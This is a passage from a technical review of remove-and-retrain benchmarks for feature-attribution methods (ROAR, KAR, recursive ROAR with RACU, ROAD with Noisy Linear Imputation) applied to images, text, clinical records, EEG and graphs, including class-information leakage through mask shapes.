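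ROAR and KAR disagree most sharply about plain SmoothGrad. On Birdsnap, SmoothGrad on gradients was the worst ranking under ROAR and the second best under KAR. A network trained on only the top tenth of its ranked pixels reached 64.64% accuracy, and one trained on only the bottom tenth reached 65.02%, both almost as high as with the whole photograph. This could happen if strongly negative scores also mark informative pixels, which is the objection that Cai and colleagues raised to the verdict on KAR.

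### Later runs on smaller images

Other groups have repeated parts of the experiment, usually to support a new attribution method and usually on less data. Sarpong and Commey say the scale is small because every point on the curve requires a full retraining.

Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2019) came closest to a replication in *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning*. They ran ROAR on Birdsnap with the same architecture, ResNet-50, and on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes, with a much smaller network. They compared eight methods at the usual five levels and trained three networks for each combination.

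Their own method, PruneGrad, simplifies the network separately for each image. It estimates each neuron's contribution to the prediction by multiplying its activation by its gradient, and switches off the neurons that contribute least. It then uses the gradient of the reduced network as the attribution map. A variant, PruneGrad-Mid, computes the scores at a late layer and enlarges them to image size, as Grad-CAM does.

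The gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop did poorly on both datasets, in line with Hooker and colleagues' results. Even with half the pixels removed, the main object remained visible and the retrained network could still recognise it. Grad-CAM, PruneGrad and PruneGrad-Mid did much better. Only PruneGrad-Mid beat Grad-CAM, although plain PruneGrad gives finer maps than Grad-CAM. Khakzar and colleagues suspect that gaps in the grainy maps leave parts of the object visible to the retrained network, whereas enlarged maps cover it completely. Hooker and colleagues saw a similar effect in the images produced with SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Both cases raise the same doubt, that a coarse map may score better because it covers more of the image and not because it is more faithful.

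Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) ran a small test of that suspicion in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*. They started from IBA, an earlier method that adds noise to a hidden layer to find the parts the network needs. Their version, InputIBA, finds such parts directly among the input pixels, which gives sharper maps.

In Zhang and colleagues' ROAR run on CIFAR-10, removing the pixels ranked highest by Integrated Gradients, Guided Backprop or DeepSHAP (an approximation to SHAP's game-theoretic scores) left accuracy unchanged until 70% of the pixels were gone. Accuracy fell much sooner for Grad-CAM, IBA, InputIBA and Extremal Perturbations, a method that searches for a smooth mask covering the region that matters most. Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbations, which give the smoothest maps, did slightly better than the other two, but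 smoothing the InputIBA maps closed its gap with them. Smoothing adds no information about the model, so at least this part of the difference came from the shape of the maps.

Both studies confirm on other data that Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop perform poorly, but they are not independent, since Khakzar, Kim and Navab worked on both. Neither reports a random control for its ROAR curves, so neither can confirm the main claim that these methods are no better than random. The Integrated Gradients curve on CIFAR-10, which is flat up to 70% removal, hints at it. In Hooker and colleagues' experiments, removing a random 70% of the pixels lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 points on each of the three datasets. If CIFAR-10 behaves similarly, Integrated Gradients did worse than random there too.

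The success of Grad-CAM also qualifies Hooker and colleagues' conclusion that only certain methods that average many maps beat a random ranking. They did not test Grad-CAM, which needs a single backward pass, and they warned that their three single-map methods should not stand for all others. The later results support this warning. Neither later study tests the strongest original claim, because neither includes SmoothGrad-Squared or VarGrad.

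A more recent run suggests that the poor result for Integrated Gradients may not extend to every version of it. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that a new variant lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 30% after 50% removal, the steepest fall among the methods compared. Plain Integrated Gradients caused no fall at that level in the run by Zhang and colleagues. The two runs may differ in network and training, so the contrast is only suggestive. The new variant was also tested by its own inventors, a weakness shared by Khakzar and colleagues' study.

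### Vision transformers

The results above from Hooker and colleagues and from Khakzar and colleagues all concern convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. Many current image models are vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and let every patch influence every other. There is little evidence from ROAR on these models.

The nearest case is *ROAR+*, a modified test in *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution* (2023), which introduces the M2IB method for models that match images with captions. *TIB* (2026), which follows the same set-up, identifies the model as CLIP with a vision transformer as its image encoder. ROAR+ replaces the most important parts of the images with average colours and the most important parts of the captions with meaningless padding tokens. It then fine-tunes the existing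 model on the altered pairs and tests it on intact ones. ROAR+ was one of the measures in the comparison, and M2IB came out ahead on almost all of them.

That design gives up two things that ROAR was built to provide. Training on altered inputs and testing on intact ones brings back the distribution shift in the opposite direction. Fine-tuning also starts from a model already trained on intact images, so a fall in performance partly measures how much the fine-tuning degraded what the model had learned. The result is informative about M2IB on this test, but it can't be compared with the tables from Hooker and colleagues.

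Hong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Information Bottleneck for Unveiling Universal Attribution to Interpret Vision Transformers*, cover many more transformers but don't retrain them. They use ROAD, which fills the removed pixels by noisy interpolation and tests the original model. They say they chose it over ROAR because the mask's shape leaks class information. On 6,000 ImageNet photographs, they average the scores after removing 20, 40, 60 and 80% of the pixels, once with the most relevant pixels removed first, where a low score is good, and once with the least relevant removed first, where a high score is good.

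Their method, CoIBA, extends IBA to several layers at once. On ViT-B/16, a standard mid-sized transformer, it scored 16.63 when the most relevant pixels were removed first (lower is better), against 17.93 for the best of six competitors. When the least relevant pixels were removed first (higher is better), it scored 73.68 against 68.80. It also led on the other four transformers in the comparison.

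The ranking of the six competing methods changed from one transformer to the next. With the most relevant pixels removed first, ViT-CX, which measures the effect of each patch on the output, was the best of the six on the large ViT-L/16 and the worst on DeiT-B/16, a mid-sized transformer trained on less data. Since the ranking changed this much between two transformers on the same photographs, there is little reason to expect the ResNet-50 ranking to hold for transformers in general. Hong and colleagues' comparison includes no random control and none of the methods that Hooker and colleagues tested, so it does not show whether the gradient or Integrated Gradients would still do worse than a random ranking on a vision transformer retrained from scratch.

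## Results on text and other data, and recomputing importance at each step

For text, the removed features are words, usually replaced with a mask token, a placeholder that marks where a word was. Deleting the words would shorten the text, and length alone can help predict the label. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) adapted ROAR in this way in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* and used a short film review to show how it can go wrong: "The movie is great. I really liked it."

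Suppose a classifier recognises this review as positive from "great" and ignores "liked". A faithful map ranks "great" first and gives every other word a score near zero. The review has ten tokens, including full stops, so removing 10% masks "great" and removing 20% also masks another word, such as "movie". A new model trained on reviews masked this way can still classify them from "liked", so its accuracy stays high and the faithful map scores poorly.

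### Recursive ROAR

Madsen and colleagues' solution is to recompute the scores after each retraining. Hooker and colleagues had suggested this for models that ignore some inputs, but thought it unnecessary for deep networks. The recursive version has five steps:

1. Train a model on the intact texts and compute an attribution map for every text.
2. Mask the 10% of tokens with the highest scores in each text, in both the training and the test data.
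3. Train a new model on the masked texts and measure its performance on the masked test texts.
4. Compute new maps from this new model and mask a further 10% of the tokens. Tokens that are already masked stay masked.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until every token is masked.

A parallel run masks random tokens as a control. In the film review, the model retrained without "great" has to rely on "liked". A faithful method therefore now ranks "liked" first, and the next round removes it.

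To check the procedure, Madsen and colleagues returned to the synthetic data with 16 features, four of them informative. They used the weights of a fitted linear model as importance scores. The recursive version gave the same accuracy curve as removing features in their true order of importance, and plain ROAR gave a worse one.

Plain ROAR can rank uninformative features above informative ones when it uses the model's weights as importance scores. Suppose the four informative features carry the signal with strengths 1, 1, 1 and 0.1, and all 16 features carry the shared noise equally. The least-squares weight of the weakest informative feature is then proportional to −0.09, and that of each uninformative feature to −0.19, because the model uses the uninformative features to cancel noise. Plain ROAR therefore deletes all 12 uninformative features before the weak informative one. If the model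 is refitted after the three strong features are removed, the weights become 0.09 and −0.01, and the weak informative feature ranks first.

### RACU, a single score for the whole curve

Madsen and colleagues summarise each curve with the relative area between curves (RACU). Let $x_i$ be the share of tokens masked at step i, $p_i$ the model's performance when the attribution method chooses the tokens, and $b_i$ its performance when the choice is random. At the last step, I, every token is masked. Then

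$$\text{RACU} = \frac{\sum_{i<I} w_i\,(g_i + g_{i+1})/2}{\sum_{i<I} w_i\,(h_i + h_{i+1})/2}$$

Here $w_i = x_{i+1} - x_i$ is the width of a step, $g_i = b_i - p_i$ is how far the method's curve lies below the random one, and $h_i = b_i - b_I$ is how far the random curve lies above its own final value. The numerator is the area between the random curve and the method's curve. The denominator is the area between the random curve and the performance with everything masked.

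Suppose that random masking gives accuracies of 90%, 80% and 50% when 0%, 50% and 100% of the tokens are masked, and that a method gives 90%, 60% and 50%. The gaps between the two curves are 0, 20 and 0 points, so the numerator is 10. The random curve lies 40, 30 and 0 points above its final value, so the denominator is 25. RACU is 10/25, or 40%. A method that left accuracy at 85% with 50% of the tokens masked would score −10%.

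The measure is only approximately invariant to the step size, although Madsen and colleagues call it invariant. Both curves start from the same intact model, so no method can beat the random baseline at 0%. In the example, a method that destroyed all the information by the halfway point would score only 60%. With 10% steps and a random curve that falls in a straight line, the highest possible score is 90%.

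### Eight text datasets and two models

The experiment covered eight classification tasks. SST contains single sentences from film reviews, and IMDB contains whole reviews. The Diabetes and Anemia tasks use hospital records that average more than 2,000 tokens. In SNLI, the task is to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The three bAbI tasks consist of questions about artificial passages, and answering them requires one, two or three sentences of the passage.

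Madsen and colleagues used two models. One was a BiLSTM with attention, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions and combines the words using learned weights. The other was RoBERTa-base, a transformer with 125 million parameters that had been pretrained with the same mask token. They fine-tuned it at each step.

They compared four attribution methods: attention weights (for the BiLSTM only), the gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, and Integrated Gradients with 50 steps. For the gradient, they took the length of the gradient vector at each word, which is never negative. They averaged every result over five random seeds. The table gives RACU scores in per cent, and higher is better.

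| Dataset | BiLSTM: attention | BiLSTM: gradient | BiLSTM: input × gradient | BiLSTM: Integrated Gradients | RoBERTa: gradient | RoBERTa: input × gradient | RoBERTa: Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anemia | 7.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 4.9 | 18.2 | 8.8 | 12.5 |
| Diabetes | 66.5 | 57.4 | 33.7 | 11.4 | 57.9 | 53.4 | 26.1 |
| IMDB | 29.8 | 3.1 | 28.4 | 32.5 | 25.4 | 16.9 | 35.1 |
| SNLI | 36.5 | 18.7 | −10.7 | −13.9 | 50.7 | 41.0 | 56.7 |
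| SST | 15.7 | 7.6 | 28.0 | 37.8 | 26.1 | 18.6 | 32.9 |
| bAbI-1 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 71.2 | 59.1 | 64.2 | 52.1 | 48.2 |
| bAbI-2 | 75.4 | 66.3 | 66.7 | 34.6 | 57.8 | 48.1 | 42.0 |
| bAbI-3 | 77.7 | 73.0 | 53.9 | 25.9 | 34.0 | 22.4 | −27.9 |

In 48 of the 56 cases, the whole 95% confidence interval lies above zero, so the method beat random masking. On ImageNet, by contrast, the gradient and Integrated Gradients did worse than random.

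The best method depended on both the task and the model, and Madsen and colleagues conclude that no general recommendation is possible. On SNLI, Integrated Gradients was the worst method for the BiLSTM (−13.9) and the best for RoBERTa (56.7). On all three bAbI tasks, it was the worst for RoBERTa. Attention ranked first on five of the eight datasets, although several earlier studies had judged it unfaithful. It also requires no extra computation, because the model already computes the attention weights.

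Integrated Gradients takes about 50 times as much computation as the plain gradient, and Madsen and colleagues found that it was rarely worth it. It came first in five of the 16 combinations of dataset and model. Four of those five were on film-review datasets, so their verdict holds on average, but the extra computation may be justified for sentiment tasks.

Recomputing importance at each step helps most clearly on the Diabetes records, which are long and repetitive. Neither the gradient nor the gradient multiplied by the input appeared faithful for either model under plain ROAR, but both did with recomputed scores. The same was true of Integrated Gradients for RoBERTa.

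The step size also matters. Madsen and colleagues reran the test masking one token at a time, up to ten tokens. On Diabetes, masking ten tokens one at a time according to Integrated Gradients reduced RoBERTa's performance to 55%, while masking about 51 at once reduced it only to 65%. On bAbI-3, masking ten tokens one at a time according to the gradient reduced performance to 30%, compared with 65% when about 30 were masked at once. So even the recursive test leaves a good deal of redundancy in place when it removes 10% of tokens at a time.

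They report the same conclusions with single-token steps. This holds for the broad conclusions, such as the dependence on task and model, but not for every ranking. For the BiLSTM on IMDB, Integrated Gradients had the highest RACU score with 10% steps but was the worst method over the first ten single-token steps.

### Which model the recursive test judges

From the second round on, the attribution method explains a retrained model instead of the original one. The map that picks out "liked" describes a network that never saw "great" in training. By the ninth round, the method is explaining a network trained on texts with four-fifths of their tokens masked. A RACU score therefore summarizes the method's performance on about ten models, and only the first is the model someone wanted to explain. Madsen and colleagues accept this and state that the test measures faithfulness for a model architecture,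 not for a specific trained model.

Recomputing the scores removes the penalty on a faithful map but does not penalize an unfaithful one. The cat classifier, for example, uses the stripes on the flank and ignores those on the tail. A faithful map deletes the flank, the retrained model switches to the tail, and the next map deletes the tail. A wrong map deletes the tail first, the retrained model uses the flank, and the next map deletes the flank. Accuracy is 90% after the first round and 60% after the second in both cases, so the test gives both maps of the original model the same result.

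Madsen and colleagues also draw a firmer conclusion from a bad result than plain ROAR allows. They argue that once the scores are recomputed, redundancy can no longer explain the result, so a method whose curve is no lower than random is not faithful. Their own experiments weaken this claim. The single-token runs show that redundancy remains when tokens are masked in 10% steps. They also computed every map for the correct label, so the pattern of masks can reveal the label. On bAbI-3, RoBERTa's performance under Integrated Gradients rose slightly at 60% masking, which they attribute to this leak. The score of −27.9 for that combination may therefore be too low.

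### Intensive-care records

Meng, Trinh and colleagues (2021), in *MIMIC-IF*, applied plain ROAR to 43,005 intensive care stays from MIMIC-IV, a public hospital database. The models use 164 variables, including respiratory rate, laboratory values, age and existing illnesses, recorded hourly over 24 hours, to predict whether a patient will die in hospital. Each removable feature is one variable in one hour, so each patient has 3,936. They replaced each removed value with the variable's average in the training data.

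Meng and colleagues removed features in steps of 10% and retrained five kinds of network, four of which read the hourly sequence. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 when a model ranks every patient who died above every patient who survived. The table gives the area under the resulting ROAR curve for those four networks, where lower is better.

| Ranking | LSTM | Temporal convolutional network | Transformer | IMV-LSTM |
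|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.615 | 0.605 | 0.662 | 0.669 |
| Gradient | 0.558 | 0.587 | 0.616 | 0.566 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.586 | 0.593 | 0.588 | 0.465 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.551 | 0.581 | 0.578 | 0.475 |
| Occlusion | 0.617 | 0.609 | 0.653 | 0.684 |
| Feature ablation | 0.438 | 0.479 | 0.425 | 0.408 |
| ArchDetect | 0.369 | 0.446 | 0.379 | 0.382 |

The three gradient-based methods beat the random ranking on the LSTM, the transformer and the IMV-LSTM (a recurrent network with built-in attention scores). Meng and colleagues consider these methods no better than guessing on the temporal convolutional network, which slides filters along the time axis. The IMV-LSTM's attention scores reached 0.533, better than random but worse than Integrated Gradients.

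These results differ from those on photographs, but much of the difference could come from how the studies treated the sign of the scores. Meng and colleagues ranked by absolute value, and when Hooker and colleagues removed the sign by squaring, the basic methods also did slightly better than random on photographs. The sign may also explain why SmoothGrad made the gradient worse on photographs but better on all four of these networks.

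ArchDetect ranked first on all four networks. It sets every input to zero, switches on one value at a time, divides the change in the model's output by that value and squares the result. Feature ablation, which replaces one value at a time and records the change in output, came second. Occlusion differs mainly in replacing blocks of neighbouring values, yet it was no better than random on three of the four networks. Such a large gap between two similar methods suggests that the ranking depends on their settings as well as their principles.

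The data are also highly redundant. Of the 164 variables, 42 are facts about the patient or the admission, such as age or a diagnosis of a chronic illness, and the hourly format repeats each of them 24 times. Meng and colleagues also filled gaps in the measurements by copying earlier or later values. If a map marks a patient's age in only one hour, plain ROAR leaves the other 23 copies in place. This redundancy may be why random deletion did so little damage. The LSTM scored 0.660 on intact data and still averaged about 0.615 over the whole random curve. Madsen and colleagues' Diabetes records come from an earlier version of the same database, and the gradient looked faithful on them only after recomputing. The weak scores of the gradient methods here may therefore understate their faithfulness.

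In *GARLIC*, a newer study of intensive-care data, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a network whose attention weights and learned links between signals also serve as an explanation. A removable feature is again one signal at one time. They retrained the network separately on the top half of the features by importance, a random half and the bottom half. The network trained on all the data performed best, followed by the top half, the random half and the bottom half. A faithful explanation should give this order, but the test used only one level of removal, at which any moderately informative method can easily pass KAR and ROAR. It also tested the explanation only on the network it was built into.

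### Time series with known answers

Real patient records don't show which values a model should use, so Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) generated 70 synthetic datasets for *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*. Each example was a grid of 50 variables over 50 time steps. They added a constant to a known block of cells for one class and subtracted it for the other. To remove a cell, they redrew its value from the random process that had generated the background.

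They tested the trained model without retraining it, so their benchmark is not a version of ROAR. Retraining was unnecessary because the redrawn values stay within the training distribution, which is possible only for data whose generating process is known. They also chose how many cells to remove by share of the total importance score instead of removing a fixed number.

Many methods performed close to a random ranking, and the choice of network affected the quality of the maps more than the choice of method did. The methods usually found the right time steps but marked almost every variable in them as important. On images, the same kinds of map could pick out the informative region. Ismail and colleagues attribute the failure to mixing time and variables in one grid, and they improved the maps by scoring the time steps first and then the variables within them.

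One of their findings that bears directly on ROAR is that the methods that made accuracy fall fastest usually had the lowest precision and recall. Precision is the share of marked cells that were informative, and recall is the share of informative cells that were marked. For a temporal convolutional network on one dataset, SmoothGrad appeared better than DeepSHAP because it had a lower area under the accuracy curve (64.0 against 68.3), but it was worse on a combined measure of precision and recall (0.294 against 0.344). The redrawn values caused no distribution shift, so that can't explain the disagreement. One possible reason is that a network needs only some of the informative cells, so replacing a few well-chosen ones lowers accuracy as much as replacing the whole block.

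### Brain recordings

Mayor-Torres, Medina-DeVilliers and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Interpretability for Deep Learning algorithms in EEG Emotion Recognition*, applied ROAR to EEG recordings from 88 young people, 40 of them autistic, who looked at photographs of faces. A separate network for each participant learned to classify the face from the recording as happy, sad, angry or afraid. Each recording is a grid of 30 electrodes by 752 time points, and each cell is one removable feature.

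They averaged the attribution maps over everyone in a group and over the four emotions, and deleted the same cells from every recording. Katakam did something similar with tables, removing a whole column from every row. Unlike the masks in the usual procedure, a mask that is the same for all recordings can't reveal the emotion. But the test doesn't measure whether a map for a single recording is faithful.

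The results are hard to interpret. Mayor-Torres and colleagues report that accuracy under SmoothGrad differed significantly from accuracy under a random mask at the 70% and 90% levels in both groups, but their test statistics don't support this. They give a p-value of 0.00155 for an F value of 3.31 with 1 and 95 degrees of freedom, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.07. Only one of the four comparisons would fall below 0.05, and only just, before any correction for multiple tests. They also describe the random mask as removing 50% of the cells, so it may not have been a matched control for the higher levels. They recommend SmoothGrad-Squared as the easiest method to implement, but their conclusion names three other methods as the more reliable ones. The study shows that ROAR can be run on such data, but it gives little reason to prefer one method over another.

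### Graphs

A graph neural network takes in a set of nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. In *GInX-Eval*, Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023) treat the edges as the removable features. At each removal level, they remove the highest-ranked edges from every graph, fine-tune the existing network on the reduced graphs and measure its accuracy on reduced test graphs. They found that deleting an edge, which may break the graph into pieces, was more informative than keeping it with a weight of zero.

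Their GInX score is one minus the test accuracy, so a higher score means that the removed edges mattered more. A further score, EdgeRank, measures whether a method puts the edges in the right order:

$$\text{EdgeRank} = \sum_{t=0,\,0.1,\,\ldots,\,0.8} (1-t)\,\bigl(\text{GInX}(t+0.1) - \text{GInX}(t)\bigr)$$

A drop in accuracy of 30 percentage points adds 0.30 to the score if it happens while the first 10% of edges are removed, but only 0.06 if it happens between 80% and 90% removal.

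Amara and colleagues used two synthetic datasets, three sets of molecules and a set of handwritten digits turned into graphs. Every dataset except one of the molecule sets comes with a known correct explanation, so they could use the correct ranking and its exact inverse as controls, along with a random ranking. They first ran a common test without retraining, which shows the network only the edges that a method marked and checks whether its prediction stays the same. The inverse ranking scored by far the best on the digits, as a random ranking did on one of the synthetic datasets.

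With fine-tuning, many popular methods, including gradient-based ones, were no better than random. GNNExplainer and PGMExplainer, which search for important parts by altering the graph, did better overall, as did most methods that train a separate model to produce explanations. Of the kinds of data tested so far, results on graphs agree best with those on photographs. This agreement is limited because fine-tuning starts from a network already trained on the intact graphs. Amara and colleagues also note that correlated edges can hide a faithful ranking, and they did not recompute the explanations after each removal.

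## How the shape of the removed region reveals the class, and debiased removal

Suppose a classifier has to decide whether an object is in the left or the right half of a picture. A good attribution map marks the object, and ROAR replaces the marked pixels with grey. The object is gone, but the grey patch is in the same half, so a newly trained network can learn the class from the position of the patch. Its accuracy stays high, and ROAR therefore gives a good map a bad score.

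*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to introduce class information leakage, where a retrained model can infer the class from the shape of the mask alone. Madsen and colleagues suspected the same leak in their masked texts.

Under KAR, where high accuracy is good, the leak inflates scores. Rong and colleagues give the example of a map that removes pixels from the top down for one class and from the bottom up for the other. A retrained network could identify the class from the mask every time, so the map would get a perfect KAR score without containing any information about which pixels matter.

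### Splitting the information in an altered image

Rong and colleagues make the argument exact with mutual information. Let C be the class, M the mask and x′ the image after removal and filling. Then

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x'\mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M\mid x')$$

The left side is all the information about the class in the altered image, which limits how accurate a retrained model can be. The terms on the right are:

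- **Feature information**, I(C; x′ | M), is what the altered image adds about the class for someone who already knows the mask. Rong and colleagues hold that a benchmark should measure this quantity.
- **Mask information**, I(C; M), is what the shape of the mask reveals on its own.
- **The mitigator**, I(C; M | x′), is what the mask would still add for someone who already has the altered image.

The equation holds for any three variables. It comes from counting the information in the image and the mask together in two ways, with either the image or the mask first.

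In the left-right example, the class carries 1 bit of information. The mask reveals all of it, so the mask information is 1 bit and the feature information is 0. With a grey fill, the grey pixels reveal the mask, so knowing the mask adds nothing to the altered image and the mitigator is 0. The sum is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit, and a retrained network can reach 100% accuracy. If the fill instead matches the background perfectly, the altered image no longer shows where the object was, so knowing the mask would add the full bit and the mitigator is 1 bit. The sum is 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, and accuracy falls to 50%, which is the right result for a map that found the object.

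Any fixed fill value has the same effect if original pixels rarely have that value. A dataset's average colour usually meets this condition, because the averages are seldom whole-number brightness levels. The mask can then be recovered exactly from the altered image, so the mitigator is zero and all the mask information counts towards the retrained model's accuracy.

For two equally common classes, I bits of information allow a best possible accuracy between (1 + I)/2 and the accuracy p ≥ 1/2 at which the binary entropy H(p) is 1 − I bits. With 0.53 bits, that range is about 77% to 90%, and the striped cats and dogs are at the top of it. So the identity shows where the information comes from, but not how much accuracy a leak adds.

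The feature information is also a narrow target, because it counts only the class information that the pixel values add to the mask. Suppose that KAR keeps exactly the pixels of the animal in a set of cat and dog photographs. If the outline is enough to identify the animal, the feature information is zero, although the kept pixels show the whole animal.

### Classifying images from their masks alone

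Rong and colleagues tested whether real attribution maps leak in this way. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 to about 85% accuracy and computed maps with eight methods: Integrated Gradients, Guided Backprop, and the SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad versions of each. They then trained new networks on the masks alone, with no pixel values. A network trained on masks from the SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients reached almost 80% accuracy.

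High mask information would do no harm if the mitigator cancelled it, so they also trained a small network of three convolutional layers to find the mask in an altered image. The network labelled each pixel as original or filled in, and with the average colour as the fill, its error rate was almost zero.

The 80% figure is plausible because an attribution map comes from a network that has already processed the image, and the map depends on the class it explains. The shape of the mask can therefore reveal much of that network's prediction. The experiment shows that this information is available to a retrained model, but it does not measure how much of it the model uses when it also has pixel values.

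Leakage could also explain why ROAR and KAR disagreed so sharply about SmoothGrad in Hooker and colleagues' Birdsnap results. Rong and colleagues found a similar disagreement on CIFAR-10. Among the four methods based on Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad was worst when the most relevant pixels were removed first and best when the least relevant were removed first. A mask that reveals the class keeps accuracy high in both tests, which counts against the map in ROAR and in its favour in KAR. Cai and colleagues attribute the disagreement to pixels with negative scores, which remain in the image after ROAR. The two explanations are compatible, since ranking by signed value also changes the shape of the mask.

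### Noisy Linear Imputation

Rong and colleagues' remedy is to fill the gaps so that the mask is hard to find. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are similar: on CIFAR-10, the correlation is 0.89 between pixels that share a side and 0.82 between diagonal neighbours. Noisy Linear Imputation therefore replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of the eight pixels around it:

$$x_{i,j} = \tfrac{1}{6}\,(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbours}) + \tfrac{1}{12}\,(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours})$$

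Direct neighbours get twice the weight of diagonal ones because they are one step away on the grid rather than two. The weights add up to 4/6 + 4/12 = 1.

In a greyscale image with brightness from 0 to 1, suppose a missing pixel has direct neighbours of 0.40, 0.42, 0.50 and 0.48, which sum to 1.80 and contribute 0.30. Its diagonal neighbours are 0.36, 0.44, 0.52 and 0.48, which also sum to 1.80 and contribute 0.15. The fill is therefore 0.45. The method adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, so the final value might be 0.52. Without the noise, a network could learn to spot filled pixels because they exactly equal the weighted average of their neighbours.

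When two missing pixels touch, each appears in the other's equation. If the known neighbours contribute 0.40 to pixel p and 0.30 to pixel q beside it, then p = 0.40 + q/6 and q = 0.30 + p/6, which gives p ≈ 0.46 and q ≈ 0.38. A large removed area produces a large system of equations, but each equation involves at most nine pixels, so a computer can solve the system quickly.

With this fill, the small detector network made many more errors, though fewer than if the mask were impossible to find. But the test removed randomly chosen pixels, whereas methods such as Grad-CAM, which was not among the eight, mark compact regions for removal. Interpolating across a wide gap gives a smooth, blurry area that may be easier to recognise, so the detector's errors on scattered pixels are weak evidence of how well the fill would hide such regions.

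Rong and colleagues also say that, ideally, the fill would make the altered image and the mask independent within each class and almost independent overall. They concede that the two can't be fully independent if both depend on the class. The new fill therefore reduces the leak but can't eliminate it. For SmoothGrad on Integrated Gradients, a mask-only network was right on almost 80% of test images, and networks retrained on images with the new fill were right on at least 60% at every removal level. The mask-only network and any of the retrained ones must give the same answer on close to 40% of the images or more, while independent networks would agree on about 10%.

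The next table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy in per cent for this method, with the most relevant pixels removed first. The network that was not retrained is the original ResNet-18.

| Pixels removed | Average colour, retrained | Average colour, not retrained | Noisy Linear, retrained | Noisy Linear, not retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 74.94 | 44.06 | 69.72 | 67.66 |
| 50% | 74.95 | 14.67 | 67.52 | 45.63 |
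| 90% | 65.18 | 10.90 | 60.37 | 24.55 |

When the removed pixels were filled with the average colour, accuracy after retraining was the same with 10% or 50% of the pixels missing, as expected if the network relied heavily on the mask. Filling them by interpolation lowered accuracy by 5 to 7 points, though some of that drop may instead have occurred because the interpolated pixels made the remaining ones harder to use.

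### Why Rong and colleagues drop retraining

Rong and colleagues reason that a fill resembling natural pixels causes less distribution shift, so the original model may be good enough for the test. To check, they ranked the eight methods at each removal level and computed rank correlations between different versions of the benchmark. The CIFAR-10 results are in the main text, and the Food-101 results, for which they trained more than a thousand networks, are in an appendix.

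| Rankings compared | CIFAR-10, average colour | CIFAR-10, Noisy Linear | Food-101, average colour | Food-101, Noisy Linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two removal orders, both retrained | −0.01 | 0.61 | −0.26 | 0.26 |
| Two removal orders, neither retrained | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.32 | −0.03 |
| Retrained and not, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| Retrained and not, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

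The rankings with and without retraining were almost unrelated with the old fill but nearly matched with the new one. Rong and colleagues conclude that retraining is no longer justified, and they call the version without it ROAD, for remove-and-debias. ROAD takes about 1% of ROAR's running time.

The correlations support this conclusion for rankings on both datasets, but the accuracies still differ widely. In the earlier table, the original network was 2 points less accurate than the retrained one with 10% of the pixels missing, 22 points less accurate at 50%, and 36 points less accurate at 90%. Distribution shift therefore remains large at high removal levels, and ROAD accuracy doesn't measure how much information is left in the image. The high correlation means only that the shift affected the eight methods in a similar way.

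ROAD takes less compute than ROAR, but it also ranks some methods differently. The rank correlation between ROAD and the original ROAR is 0.66 on CIFAR-10 and 0.61 on Food-101. The 0.84 is for two tests that both use the new fill. Whether ROAD's ranking is an improvement depends on how much of ROAR's ranking came from the leak.

The claim that ROAD ranks methods consistently across removal orders is weaker. It holds on CIFAR-10, but on Food-101 the correlation between the two orders without retraining was −0.03, lower than the 0.32 with the old fill. Rong and colleagues call this a slight decrease and note that the curves on Food-101 are often so close that small differences change the ranking. That may explain the result, but it also means that ROAD did not separate the methods reliably on the larger photographs. Hong and colleagues, who used ROAD on vision transformers in 2025, reported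 the two orders separately, which on this evidence is safer than relying on either one.

### How much of the disagreement came from the leak

Rong and colleagues suggest that leakage may cause a major share of the disagreement between removal orders, but a result in their appendix counts against this. They also filled the gaps with a generative adversarial network, a model trained to produce realistic images. Its fills were the hardest for the detector network to find, so they should have leaked least. Yet the rank correlation between the two orders on CIFAR-10 was only 0.32 with retraining and −0.07 without, compared with 0.61 and 0.58 for Noisy Linear Imputation.

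One possible reason is that a generative network adds problems. In one example, it gave a dog markings missing from the original photograph, and at 90% removal it produced visible artefacts. Rong and colleagues recommend against it for these reasons, and because it needs a lot of training and tuning. The result still shows that a fill can hide the mask better yet give less consistent rankings, so more consistent rankings alone can't prove that a benchmark leaks less.

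They also argue that perfect agreement might not be desirable. A method can be good at finding irrelevant pixels but bad at ordering the relevant ones, and the two removal orders would then rightly rank it differently. This is a fair point, but it weakens their case for ROAD, because if some disagreement is legitimate, a higher correlation between the orders is not in itself evidence of a better test.

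### A fill that differs from the reference input

Cai and colleagues argue that, because many attribution methods measure importance relative to a reference input, the test should remove features by setting them to their values in that input. Otherwise, the score and the test measure the effects of different changes.

In a model that adds up weighted pixel values, a white pixel (value 1) in the middle of a white ball might have a weight of 0.3. Integrated Gradients with a black reference image gives the pixel a score of 0.3, which is how much the output falls if the pixel turns black. Noisy Linear Imputation fills the pixel from its white neighbours, so its value stays close to 1 and the output hardly changes. The pixel therefore looks unimportant in the test, although its score was correct for a change to black.

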